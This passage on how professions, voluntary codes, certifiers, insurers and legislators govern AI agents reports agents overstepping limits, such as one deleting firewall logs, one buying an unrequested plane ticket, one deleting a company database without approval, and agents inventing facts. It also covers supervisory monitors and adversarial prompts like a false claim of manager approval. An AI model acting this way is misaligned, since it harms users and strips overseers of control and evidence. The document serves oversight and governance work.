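Engineering has the strictest rule. In the United States, a professional engineer may seal a design only if she was in "responsible charge" of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers takes this to mean active involvement from conception to completion, so reviewing finished drawings isn't enough. In a 2024 case, the society's ethics board concluded that an engineer who sealed drawings made with an AI drafting tool after only a cursory review had not been in responsible charge.

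Under this definition, an engineer couldn't ask an agent to design a footbridge and then check the result, however carefully. She would have to make the important decisions herself, such as the load the bridge must carry and the type of structure, and let the agent work out the details. She would lose some of the agent's speed, but she would know why the bridge had its shape and would be more likely to notice an option the agent had wrongly rejected. Such a rule could have helped Ortiz when the agent left out the text message.

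| Profession | Who answers | What that person must check | Records and disclosure | Does the text cover agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (California) | The lawyer; managers answer for the firm's policies | All output she uses, and every document before filing | Consider telling the client; follow the court's disclosure rules | Yes, in guidance |
| Audit (UK) | The audit firm and the auditor who signs | Depends on the task, the tool's test results and the other audit work | Use of the tool and the work that followed, in the audit file | Yes, in guidance |
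| Brokerage (US) | The firm and its supervisors | Whatever a reasonable system of supervision requires | FINRA suggests logs and tracking of agents' actions | Yes, as points to consider |
| Medicine (US) | The doctor | Whether the recommendation is right for the patient | Her reasons for departing from the recommendation | Mainly about AI that gives advice |
| Engineering (US) | The engineer who seals the design | The design decisions, from the start | Her seal and signature | Only through the general rule |

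### Rules written for human assistants

Critics object that the professions designed their rules for human assistants, whose work a supervisor can read and whose habits she gets to know. If a junior lawyer's research is careless on one point, the partner knows to check the rest. A junior who is unsure will often ask. But an agent may handle eight points well and invent the ninth in the same confident prose. Ruppert acknowledges that agents lack tacit knowledge and may also lack the "transparency and predictability" that traditional supervision assumes.

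Agents can also work through more material than a supervisor has time to read. In Filevine's example, an agent goes through 10,000 pages of medical records and writes a chronology. At two minutes a page, a lawyer would need more than 330 hours to read the records herself. She may as well write the chronology if she has to read them all, but otherwise she is signing a document based on pages that no person at her firm has read. Filevine would have the agent link each statement to its source, which makes it quick to check what is in the chronology but doesn't reveal what is missing.

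Supporters can reply that professionals have never checked everything themselves. Auditors test samples, and doctors rely on laboratory results without repeating the analysis. They trust these methods because someone has measured the error rates. The FRC's contract example applies the same idea to an agent, and shows that a regulator can accept supervision without a person reading each item.

This is a good reply for audit but less convincing elsewhere. An auditor seeks reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no important errors, so she can tolerate a few misclassified contracts if her other tests are strong. A lawyer can't cite nine cases to a judge if one of them is invented. The FRC's tool also follows steps that people designed, whereas an agent that chooses its own steps is much harder to test in advance. And a large audit firm has a team to run the tests, while Ortiz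 might work alone.

Another reply is to use software to help with supervision. In *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI*, Ma and Nay describe a chatbot that answers regulatory questions while several "supervisory agents" monitor it. One sends the question and the chatbot's answer to a lawyer if the question falls outside the chatbot's field. Others end the conversation if they detect an attack or personal data. Ma and Nay compare this to the alarm that alerts a driver to take back control of a self-driving car. Nay runs a company that sells such technology. The paper's case study illustrates the design but doesn't measure how many problems it misses.

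Even a good supervisory agent changes the lawyer's job. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are wrong, and the supervisory agent catches 38. The lawyer never sees the other two, but she is still responsible for them. It would be unfair to discipline her for not reading them, but reasonable to ask how she chose the supervisory agent, whether she tested it, and whether she occasionally read a random sample of the answers it let through. The FRC suggests using a different model for the checking, since it may not share the first one's weaknesses.

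Existing professional rules therefore work well when a person can check an agent's output against its sources, as with the nine cases, or when a firm has good evidence of how often the agent fails. Without either, a duty to supervise just leaves the professional to take the blame for errors she couldn't have found. The better rule would be not to use the agent for that task yet. The FRC comes close to this when it says that one reason for a firm to tighten control over when and how staff use a tool is that review may not reliably catch the tool's errors.

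Requiring a professional's signature also costs money. If the roofer couldn't afford Ortiz, he might use an agent to write his response to the court, and it could be much better than anything he would write unaided. Forbidding this would protect him from the agent's mistakes but leave him without help. Professionals earn their living from work that only they may do, so they aren't neutral judges of how much of it needs their signature. Requiring a signature makes more sense for work like designing a bridge, where a mistake could seriously harm someone who can't detect it, than for every letter about an unpaid bill.

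Professional rules also don't apply to people outside the professions. Most people who use agents at work, including the freelance web designer whose agent deleted her client's photos, have no licence to lose.

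## Codes of practice for supervising agents outside the licensed professions

An office administrator, a programmer or a research assistant can supervise AI agents without passing an exam or joining a professional body. Governments, companies and individual experts have written voluntary codes of practice for this work, but the codes differ on which tasks an agent should do at all.

Suppose Hannah Price, who runs the office of a small charity in Leeds, wants an agent to merge duplicate entries in a database of 12,000 donors and then email everyone an invitation to the annual dinner. Two entries for "J. Smith" at one address may be the same person or a father and son, and a wrong merge could erase the record of the son's donations. She also can't take back an email once the agent has sent it.

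### OpenAI's seven practices

In 2023, when agents could do much less than they can now, OpenAI published an early code, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required the user's approval, the user could have done the shopping himself, and the airline could have insisted on dealing with a human. Because each can blame the others, the paper calls for everyone to agree on minimum practices for each party, so that it is clear afterwards who fell short. It also calls for at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

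They divide the work among a model developer, a "system deployer" and a user. Their system deployer builds and runs the product around the model, so it is closer to an agent provider than to an organisation like the charity. They suggest seven practices:

- **Suitability:** the agent provider or the user checks that the agent can do the task reliably.
- **Limits and approval:** the user approves important actions, and any of the three parties can block others entirely.
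- **Cautious defaults:** the developer, with the provider's help, trains the agent to avoid disruption and not to spend the user's money unasked.
- **Visibility:** the provider shows the user a ledger of what the agent has done.
- **Automatic monitoring:** the provider or the user has a second AI system check the first.
- **Traceability:** each agent carries an identifier that leads back to a person, which a bank, for example, could demand before dealing with it.
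- **A way to stop it:** the provider makes sure that the user can always shut the agent down.

The first practice is hard because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole task in realistic conditions as well as the separate steps.

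Stopping an agent halfway can also cause trouble. In their example, someone switches off an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations. They suggest that the agent should already have prepared a message telling those two people that the meeting may not happen. If Price stopped her agent after 4,000 emails, she would need a similar message, or at least a list of who had already been emailed.

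The paper is more a list of subjects for a code than a finished code. It leaves dozens of questions open, including whether people should spend a minimum time on each approval, and it doesn't cover protecting agents from hijackers. Shavit and colleagues also warn against treating their three roles as a fixed division of responsibility. They would expect more of a hospital doctor who uses an agent for diagnosis, but more of the company if it sells the same agent to patients as an app. That is sensible, but it means their list alone could not settle a dispute.

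### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched a much fuller code in January 2026 and revised it in May after more than 60 companies had commented. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. It is voluntary, and it is separate from the discussion paper on legal liability that IMDA published with a group of lawyers. It has four "dimensions":

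1. Assess the risks and limit them in advance.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable.
3. Use technical controls and processes.
4. Enable end users to act responsibly.

Under the first, an organisation decides whether a task suits an agent. It considers how bad a mistake would be, which depends on things like access to sensitive data and whether anyone can undo the action. It also considers how likely a mistake is, which depends on how much freedom the agent has, how complex the task is and how much untrusted material the agent encounters on the web.

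Dayos, a software company, did this before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how much harm an error could do, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Price could sort her task the same way. The agent could merge entries with the same name, email address and date of birth, and ask her about the J. Smiths.

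IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits written only in the agent's instructions. If the agent shouldn't delete donor records, the charity should give it an account that can't delete them. Users also shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have.

Under the second dimension, an organisation divides responsibility among its own people. Its leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. At a small charity, Price may have to do all four jobs. The organisation also decides when the agent must stop for approval. IMDA's examples are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions like payments and messages, and unusual behaviour like choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal.

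Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, for instance, translates a cryptic line of computer commands into a plain statement that the commands will back up a database without changing it. For the riskiest actions, a supervisor might have to write down her reasons before approving or rejecting them. IMDA also wants organisations to check the supervisors by measuring how often they reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they decide.

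The third dimension covers testing, gradual introduction and monitoring. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, began in October 2025 by giving coding agents only to its own staff, for use on less critical systems. It didn't let the agents connect to outside tools until it had built central logging and a list of approved connections. Once an agent is in use, the organisation should log its actions, set alerts and decide in advance which alerts will stop it. The agent should not go ahead if its supervisor can't be reached.

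### What Singapore asks of end users

The fourth dimension puts duties on users but makes the organisation responsible for preparing them. IMDA distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers, from staff who use agents in their own work.

Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which human to contact if it goes wrong. IMDA also suggests that an organisation might ask customers to double-check everything the agent tells them. This is a weak safeguard, and the courts in the Air Canada and Google cases rejected similar arguments.

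Staff should get the same information, plus training in how to instruct the agent, when not to use it and how it typically fails, for example by inventing facts or repeating a failed step. They should also keep practising the work themselves, so that if the agent handles the donor database for two years and then breaks down a week before the dinner, somebody at the charity still knows how to produce a guest list.

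This is more realistic than simply telling users that they are responsible, but the evidence behind it is thin. Most of the framework's case studies come from the companies they describe, and few give any figures for mistakes. In one case study, Stability Solutions runs 26 agents around the clock on a system meant to have access to as much of the company's information as possible. IMDA includes it because the company put stricter controls on an agent that talks to outsiders, but the internal agents are hard to reconcile with the framework's own advice to give each agent only the access it needs.

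### The cybersecurity agencies' guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is more cautious. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency wrote it with four counterparts from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first guidance on securing agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of those five countries.

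The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest considering simpler alternatives, including dropping a task that isn't worth doing.

The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that installs security updates and can change almost any file on a company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying the records that would have shown what the employee was doing. Its permissions allow the deletion, and it doesn't consider who is asking. The agencies would give such an agent only the access that updates require, prevent it from altering logs, and require a person to approve any request to delete them.

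Their advice for the three stages of a task is roughly as follows:

- **Before:** work out how an attacker might misuse the agent, decide who is legally accountable for it, rehearse what to do if it goes wrong, and start with little access and little freedom.
- **During:** monitor what the agent does, require human approval for high-impact actions, and make it stop and ask when it is uncertain.
- **After:** audit the logs, compare what the agent reported with what it actually did, and be ready to go back to an earlier version.

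The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. This is probably their most useful rule, because an agent that decides when to ask will ask only when it recognises a risk. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not ask for approval first.

The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, and an ordinary office can't follow much of the rest of it. Price, for example, can't make her agent prove cryptographically that nobody has altered its code. She could still copy the database first and give the agent a separate account that can't delete records. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again described human oversight as a critical safeguard, particularly where an agent's actions could affect sensitive information.

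### Norms in software work

Programmers have used agents more than most people, and some of them have written much shorter rules. Bach, Bach and Bolton (2026), in *Principles of Responsible Work*, start from the idea that software can't bear responsibility, because it can't act in good faith or suffer consequences. They regard an agent as a tool that a person operates, even when nobody is watching it, so they always hold the operator responsible for what it does. They would do so even if agents were highly reliable, because somebody still has to put things right when one fails.

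The operator must be skilled and prepared enough for the task, watch for problems, and plan for outages of the AI service. She must also have real power to reject the agent's work. Without it, she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who is there to take the blame for a machine's failure.

Bach and colleagues also explain why employers may not give the operator that power. Suppose a programmer needs five hours to write a piece of software. An agent writes it in ten minutes, but she needs four hours to check it properly. Her manager, who bought the agent to save time, expects the work before lunch. If the software fails, he can blame her work, and she can say that he rushed her. This makes it hard to accept that the operator is always responsible. Bach and colleagues allow people to share or decline responsibility under a clear procedure, but few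 junior employees could comfortably tell their manager that they decline it. It would be fairer to hold the operator responsible only as far as she had the time and authority to check.

Open-source software projects have a practical reason to settle who is responsible for AI-written code, since their volunteers have to review code sent by strangers. The Linux kernel's rules bar agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that a contributor has the right to submit the code. A person must review the code, add the line and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool. LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, adopted a policy in January 2026 that requires contributors to read AI-written code themselves before asking anyone else to review it. The policy also bans agents that post or act in the project without a person's approval.

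Other projects have refused AI-written code altogether. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned it in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which simulates computers in software, decided in 2025 to decline it because contributors could not be sure they had the right to submit it. A promise to take responsibility doesn't solve that problem if the contributor cannot find out where the code came from.

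Addy Osmani, an engineer at Google who writes about coding with AI, proposes that the engineer write a detailed specification, let the agent do most of the work, and then review and test the result. This suits code, which an engineer can test and discard before anyone uses it, but it suits Price's invitations less well because the harm happens when the agent sends them, before the final review.

### Where the codes agree and conflict

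| Demand | Shavit and colleagues | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Bach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Block some actions entirely | Minimum tools and data; no more access than the user has | Minimum access, with each request checked | Not specified |
| Approval of irreversible steps | Yes, where even a small chance of error is too much | Yes, including payments, deletions and messages | Yes; designers or operators choose which steps | The operator can reject any work |
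| Logs | A ledger the user can see | Permanent records, with priority for high-risk actions | All operations, where the agent can't alter them | Not specified |
| Responsible person | At least one person or company | The organisation and its overseers, with duties for each team | Whoever the organisation assigns | The operator |
| Training | Not specified | Detailed, for staff who use agents | General AI literacy | Enough skill for the tool and the task |
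| Incident reporting | Mostly an open question | Users report faults to a named contact | Rehearsed response plans; sharing information about threats | May include reporting to clients or authorities |

The three longer codes all recommend that an agent have little access and that a person approve steps nobody can undo. Their agreement is some evidence that these measures work, but it doesn't prove it. The codes draw on the same ideas from computer security, and none of them compares organisations that followed the advice with organisations that didn't.

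They disagree most about which tasks to give an agent. One of IMDA's case studies is a payroll agent at the data company Terminal 3. The head of human resources sets a maximum for the month's total payment, special hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details. Payroll is sensitive and not low-risk, so the cybersecurity agencies would presumably advise against using an agent for it. The agencies' guidance is not entirely consistent, though, since it also explains how to control agents that take high-impact actions. IMDA's approach seems better for a company that can build such controls, and the agencies' approach for one that can't. A donor database contains personal data, so on a strict reading of the agencies' advice, Price shouldn't use an agent on it.

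The codes also differ on who must be accountable for an agent. Bach and colleagues always require a human being, while Shavit and colleagues would accept a company. IMDA wants each agent's identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Allowing a supervising agent is a mistake unless a person is accountable for it, because otherwise one piece of software would be accountable for another.

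Guidance on disclosure also differs. Bach and colleagues see no need for a responsible worker to tell clients that she used AI, since people use all sorts of tools. The Linux project asks contributors to name the tool, and IMDA wants customers to know when they are talking to an agent. The Linux rule is more convincing for work that someone else will review, because reviewers can check more carefully if they know which mistakes to expect.

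The agencies recommend monitoring everything an agent does, including its internal reasoning, although they admit that the logs can be huge and repetitive. Shavit and colleagues worry that so much monitoring would invade users' privacy. IMDA's advice to start with high-risk actions is a reasonable compromise. A list of the entries the agent merged, with the original versions, would be more useful to the charity than thousands of pages of the agent's reasoning.

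The biggest gap is that no code sets a deadline for telling people outside the organisation that an agent has exposed or deleted their data. The delay in reporting the Medicare breach shows why one is needed. The charity could fill the gap by adding one sentence that promises to tell affected donors within, say, three days.

### Demands that are too vague to test

An outsider can check some of these rules in minutes. To find out whether an agent can delete donor records, Price can tell it to delete a fictitious one. IMDA recommends this kind of test for OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. Price can also check whether the agent can alter its own log and whether it stops before sending an email.

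Other demands are much harder to apply. Bach and colleagues require an operator to be "sufficiently" skilled, prepared and alert, but don't explain how to measure this. The agencies don't define "low-risk". IMDA wants oversight to be "meaningful", and often only asks organisations to "consider" a measure. An organisation that briefly considered keeping logs and decided against it has arguably done what IMDA asked.

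A low rejection rate may mean that the agent makes few mistakes or, as IMDA warns, that supervisors are approving everything without looking. Suppose the agent proposes 600 merges and Price correctly rejects 6. She caught every mistake if the agent made only 6, but missed 54 if it made 60. Her rejection rate is 1% either way. To tell the difference, a colleague could recheck 100 of the merges she approved. He would find no mistakes in the first case and would expect to find about nine in the second.

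Vague wording is useful because IMDA is writing for banks, software companies and government departments at once, and a precise rule for one could be absurd for another. But someone has to turn the general advice into precise rules for each kind of work. For the charity, the rules might be that the agent works on a copy of the database, that Price approves every merge where the dates of birth differ or are missing, and that she sends ten invitations to colleagues before the agent sends the rest.

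### How a voluntary code becomes binding

The simplest way to make the code binding is to put it in a contract. If the charity hires a company to clean up its database, the contract could require human approval before any deletion. If the company's agent then deleted 500 donors without approval, the charity could claim for breach of contract without proving that the company was careless. Insurers could make the same rule a condition of cover, and employers could add it to their staff rules. IMDA advises organisations to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts with suppliers.

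A promise to "follow the Singapore framework" would be almost worthless, because so much of the framework consists of things to consider. The parties should instead copy out the specific rules they want. Even then, a donor who lost money because of the deletion would usually need another basis for a claim.

In a negligence case, he could use the code as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. Shavit and colleagues hoped their practices might inform courts in this way, though they distinguished them from the legal standard of care. Under a British statute, breaking an advisory rule in the Highway Code isn't an offence in itself, but a court can consider it when deciding whether a driver was at fault. No such statute covers the agent codes, so a judge would decide how much weight to give them. A precise rule that most organisations already follow would probably carry much more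 weight than an ambitious new one that few have adopted.

Following common practice isn't always enough, however. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held that these owners should have done so, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Radios were cheap, and so is copying a database before an agent edits it. A court might well expect the charity to make a copy even if most charities don't.

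A published code also makes it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen an accident. In May 2026, six government agencies issued guidance warning that agents might delete their logs, so a company whose agent does this now has to explain why it ignored the warning. The guidance carries a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice, but a court could still treat it as evidence that the risk was known. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, from the law firm Crowell, already lists "mandatory human approval for high-risk actions" among the practices that organisations should adopt.

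The claimant would still have to show that breaking the code caused his loss. If the charity kept no logs and its agent merged his record with his father's, the missing logs didn't cause the error, although they might make it harder for the charity to defend itself. A charity that breaks its own strict rules might also look worse in court than one that never wrote any, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep internal rules vague.

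Legislators can reduce this problem by rewarding organisations that adopt and follow a good code. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued over a data breach has a defence to certain claims if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. A similar law for agents would give the charity a reason to write precise rules, but the charity would have to prove that it had followed them.

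## Certifying supervisors, organisations and agents

A charity that writes good rules for its agents may still have to convince a donor, an insurer or a court that it follows them. It could ask an outsider to check and issue a certificate. The outsider might examine the agent's supervisor, the organisation or the agent itself.

Suppose Hannah Price passes an exam on managing AI agents, an auditor approves her charity's procedures, and a testing company approves the agent that merges the charity's donor records. The exam shows that Price knew the answers on the day. The audit shows that the charity has a procedure for approving merges and seems to use it. The test shows that the agent behaved acceptably in the situations the testers tried. If they never tried a father and son with the same initial, surname and address, the agent could still propose merging their records, and Price could still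 approve the merge at the end of a long day.

Price and the charity could legally do without any of these certificates. A licence is stricter, because using an agent without one would be illegal.

### An AI driver's licence

One proposal would require an "AI driver's licence" for anyone who uses an advanced AI system. Applicants would take an online course on the technical and ethical risks, pass a test and prove their identity. This would take roughly 5 to 12 hours and cost little. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and national governments would enforce them. Companies that offer advanced systems would have to check that their users hold a licence.

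The proposal uses the EU AI Act's high-risk category to decide which systems are advanced. That category fits agents badly because it depends mostly on what a system is for. A recruiter who ranks job applicants with AI would need a licence, but the freelance web designer whose agent deleted her client's photos would not. A definition based on what the system can do would cover her, but also almost everyone who uses a recent model.

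The comparison with driving is also weaker than it sounds, because a learner driver has to show an examiner that she can drive, while an online test would show only that she knows about risks such as agents deleting files. The licence, which is still only a proposal, is meant mainly to prevent misuse, but a fraudster could pass the test too. It would hinder him mostly by recording who he is.

### Exams for managers of agents

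Commercial certificates are already on sale. In June 2026 Certiprof (2026), a certification company in Miami, launched an "AI Agent Manager" certificate, which it describes as the world's first. For $250, or $150 in Latin America, candidates get study material, a practice exam and a supervised final exam. The syllabus covers governance, monitoring and risk, redesigning work for teams of people and agents, ethics and regulation, and measuring business benefits.

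Certiprof says it aligned the syllabus with emerging frameworks from ISO, the US standards agency NIST and the EU AI Act, but that doesn't mean ISO, NIST or the EU approved it. The company's announcement also contains no evidence that people who pass are better at catching an agent's mistakes. A practical exam could measure this. For example, an examiner could give Price 100 proposed merges, 8 of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones and how many of the good ones she rejects.

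### The EU's literacy duty

The EU puts the duty on organisations instead. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has required AI providers and deployers to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains how an amendment changed the duty on 27 July 2026. Organisations originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy, but now they must take measures to "support the development" of it.

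The new duty is weaker. A dental practice in Dublin that gave its receptionist a useless course might have struggled under the old wording to argue that it had done its best to make her literate enough. The new wording requires only that the course be a suitable measure given her knowledge, the agent and the patients it affects. Neither version requires her to hold a certificate.

Interface suggests grouping staff by how they use AI rather than by seniority. Everyone would learn the basic risks and whom to tell about a problem. People who need AI for their jobs, such as receptionists, would also learn how their systems fail and how to check the output. People who oversee high-risk systems would have their competence assessed at least once a year and whenever the system changes.

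But Interface advises against certifying AI literacy yet, because nobody has a good way to measure it at work. It cites a 2024 review which found that existing tests were designed for students and the general public, that few had been validated beyond a basic level, and that none had been tried across cultures. A certificate based on such tests could become a formality and create a market for untested courses. This is a good argument against a general certificate, but an employer can still test its own staff on the agent they use.

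### Auditing the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern its use of AI. An auditor examines the organisation's policies, risk assessments and governance, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. At a retailer whose AI agent handles refunds, for instance, the auditor might ask who approved the agent, what risks they considered, how staff learned to use it, and what the retailer did after the last serious complaint.

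The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year, according to Sprinto's *Certification Frequency*. The certification body can suspend or withdraw it if the organisation leaves serious problems uncorrected. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets competence requirements for certification bodies (EVS, *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems*, 2025).

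This is useful evidence that a company will notice and deal with problems, but much weaker evidence about any particular agent. The retailer could have a well-run complaints procedure even if its agent causes many of the complaints.

### Testing the agent

AIUC-1 is a standard for agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that an agent gets a full audit each year and technical tests every quarter.

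AIUC runs the technical tests, which include thousands of adversarial prompts, or messages designed to make the agent misbehave. For example, a tester might tell a refund agent that the manager has already approved a £900 payment. An outside auditor also reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited to do this work. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that the British standards company now offers the audit too.

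Withstanding thousands of attacks is stronger evidence of an agent's security than a company's written policy against them. But attacks don't represent ordinary work. A scheduling agent could resist every attempt to steal patient records and still overlook the word "urgent" in a free-text note, so a dental practice should also test the agent on the practice's own past appointments.

The certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit, with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. A vendor can meet some of the requirements on safety and effects on society with documents alone.

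### Independent verification organisations

American legislators have been considering a public version of this system, in which the government approves private assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom, which campaigns for the idea, describes the basic model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets safety goals, competing expert organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies volunteer for checks to gain customers' trust and more legal certainty.

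The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have made the checks compulsory for the largest developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office explains that under Section 112, a federal centre would license IVOs. Any developer that builds the most advanced models and has revenue above $500 million would have to hire one. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its published safety framework and whether that framework was good enough.

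The IVOs would look for catastrophic risks, not everyday mistakes. The draft's successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A swollen jaw is far outside that definition, so a dental practice would learn very little about its scheduling agent from an IVO's approval. Most companies that merely use AI would have no duties under the June draft, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

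The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would apply the IVO requirement only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would need a new assessment at least every six months. The bill is pending before a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes binding safeguards as stalled in Congress. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

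The states have gone further. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's AISMA as the only AI law in the country that requires a third-party audit. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot scheme. California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January. The state has until the start of 2028 to publish its criteria for choosing IVOs, and no company has to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

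| Scheme | What it assesses | How often | Who assesses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI driver's licence | The user | Once, unless new models call for more training | Independent issuers | Proposal |
| AI Agent Manager | The manager | One exam | Certiprof | On sale |
| EU literacy duty | The employer's efforts to train staff | Continuing duty | No certificate required | In force, in weaker form since July |
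| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's procedures | Every year | Accredited certification bodies | In use |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | AIUC and auditors it has accredited | In use |
| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers' control of catastrophic risk | At least every six months | Federally licensed IVOs | Bill, not passed |
| California's SB 813 | AI systems and models, if a company volunteers | Not specified | IVOs chosen by the state | Signed; criteria due by 2028 |

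### How insurers could make certificates matter

Insurers can reward certification with lower premiums, without any new law. Suppose that each year 1 in 50 businesses using an uncertified agent to handle refunds loses £50,000, and that certification halves the expected loss per business from £1,000 to £500. The insurer could then cut each business's annual premium by up to £500. If the agent's provider has 200 customers, together they could save up to £100,000 a year, which gives the provider a good reason to pay for an audit.

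Insurers can also attach conditions to their policies. A policy might cover the refund agent only while its certificate is valid and the approval step for large refunds is switched on. Or it might exclude losses caused by AI unless the business buys extra cover, which the insurer sells only for certified agents.

None of this works well while insurers cover AI by accident. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is "silent", meaning that their policies neither include nor exclude it. An insurer that doesn't charge for a risk can't offer a discount for reducing it. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said that their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

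Some insurers have started to address AI explicitly in their policies. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. Armilla assesses a company's AI tool, and the policy covers certain claims if the tool later performs worse than expected. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. AIUC links its certificate to insurance through Lloyd's, as its co-founder Rajiv Dattani discusses in Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*.

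It isn't clear how far the exclusions will spread. Law professor Anat Lior, who also advises an insurer, told Douglas that AI is too general a technology for insurers to exclude broadly, and that policies for doctors and software companies already cover much of it. Lior expects insurers to rewrite their policies only after a very large loss.

### What a certificate could do for buyers and courts

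The best argument for certification is that buyers can't judge an agent's safety themselves. Suppose one scheduling agent loses an urgent note once in 10,000 appointments and costs £30 a month, while another loses one in 500 and costs £20. In a week's trial, a small dental practice would probably see no mistakes from either, so it would buy the cheaper one. The careful provider would then have to cut its price, and probably its testing. A trustworthy certificate would let that provider charge more for a safer agent. Having one assessor test an agent thoroughly also costs less than having 5,000 practices test it badly.

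A certificate could also help courts. According to Douglas, researchers who examined 559 US federal court opinions involving AI found that judges had mostly relied on existing legal doctrines. In a negligence case, a well-known standard for testing agents could serve as evidence of reasonable care, just as a code of practice could.

California gives this evidence sensible weight. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A provider could show the court that its agent had passed, and the injured patient could answer that the auditor never tested free-text notes. If passing were a complete defence, the patient would lose because of a gap in the auditor's test.

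### Agents that change after the test

A certificate applies to an agent as it was when tested, and agents change quickly. If a provider updates its agent every six weeks, customers will use eight or nine versions in a year, and quarterly tests can cover only four of them. The customer can also change the agent, for example by connecting it to the billing system a month after the audit.

Supporters can reply that much of the testing is automatic, so a provider could repeat it overnight after each update. That is a good reply for changes the provider makes. The certificate should name the version it covers and lapse if the provider releases a substantially different one without testing it. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter to include new kinds of attack. But no assessor can keep up with every customer's settings, so the dental practice would still have to check what its agent can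 do after connecting a new tool.

### Assessors who depend on their clients

Companies usually choose and pay their own assessors. An assessor that fails a client may lose next year's fee, and one with a reputation for being "fast and easy" may attract more clients. Zeltser compares these assessors to credit-rating agencies, whose inflated ratings of their clients' products contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

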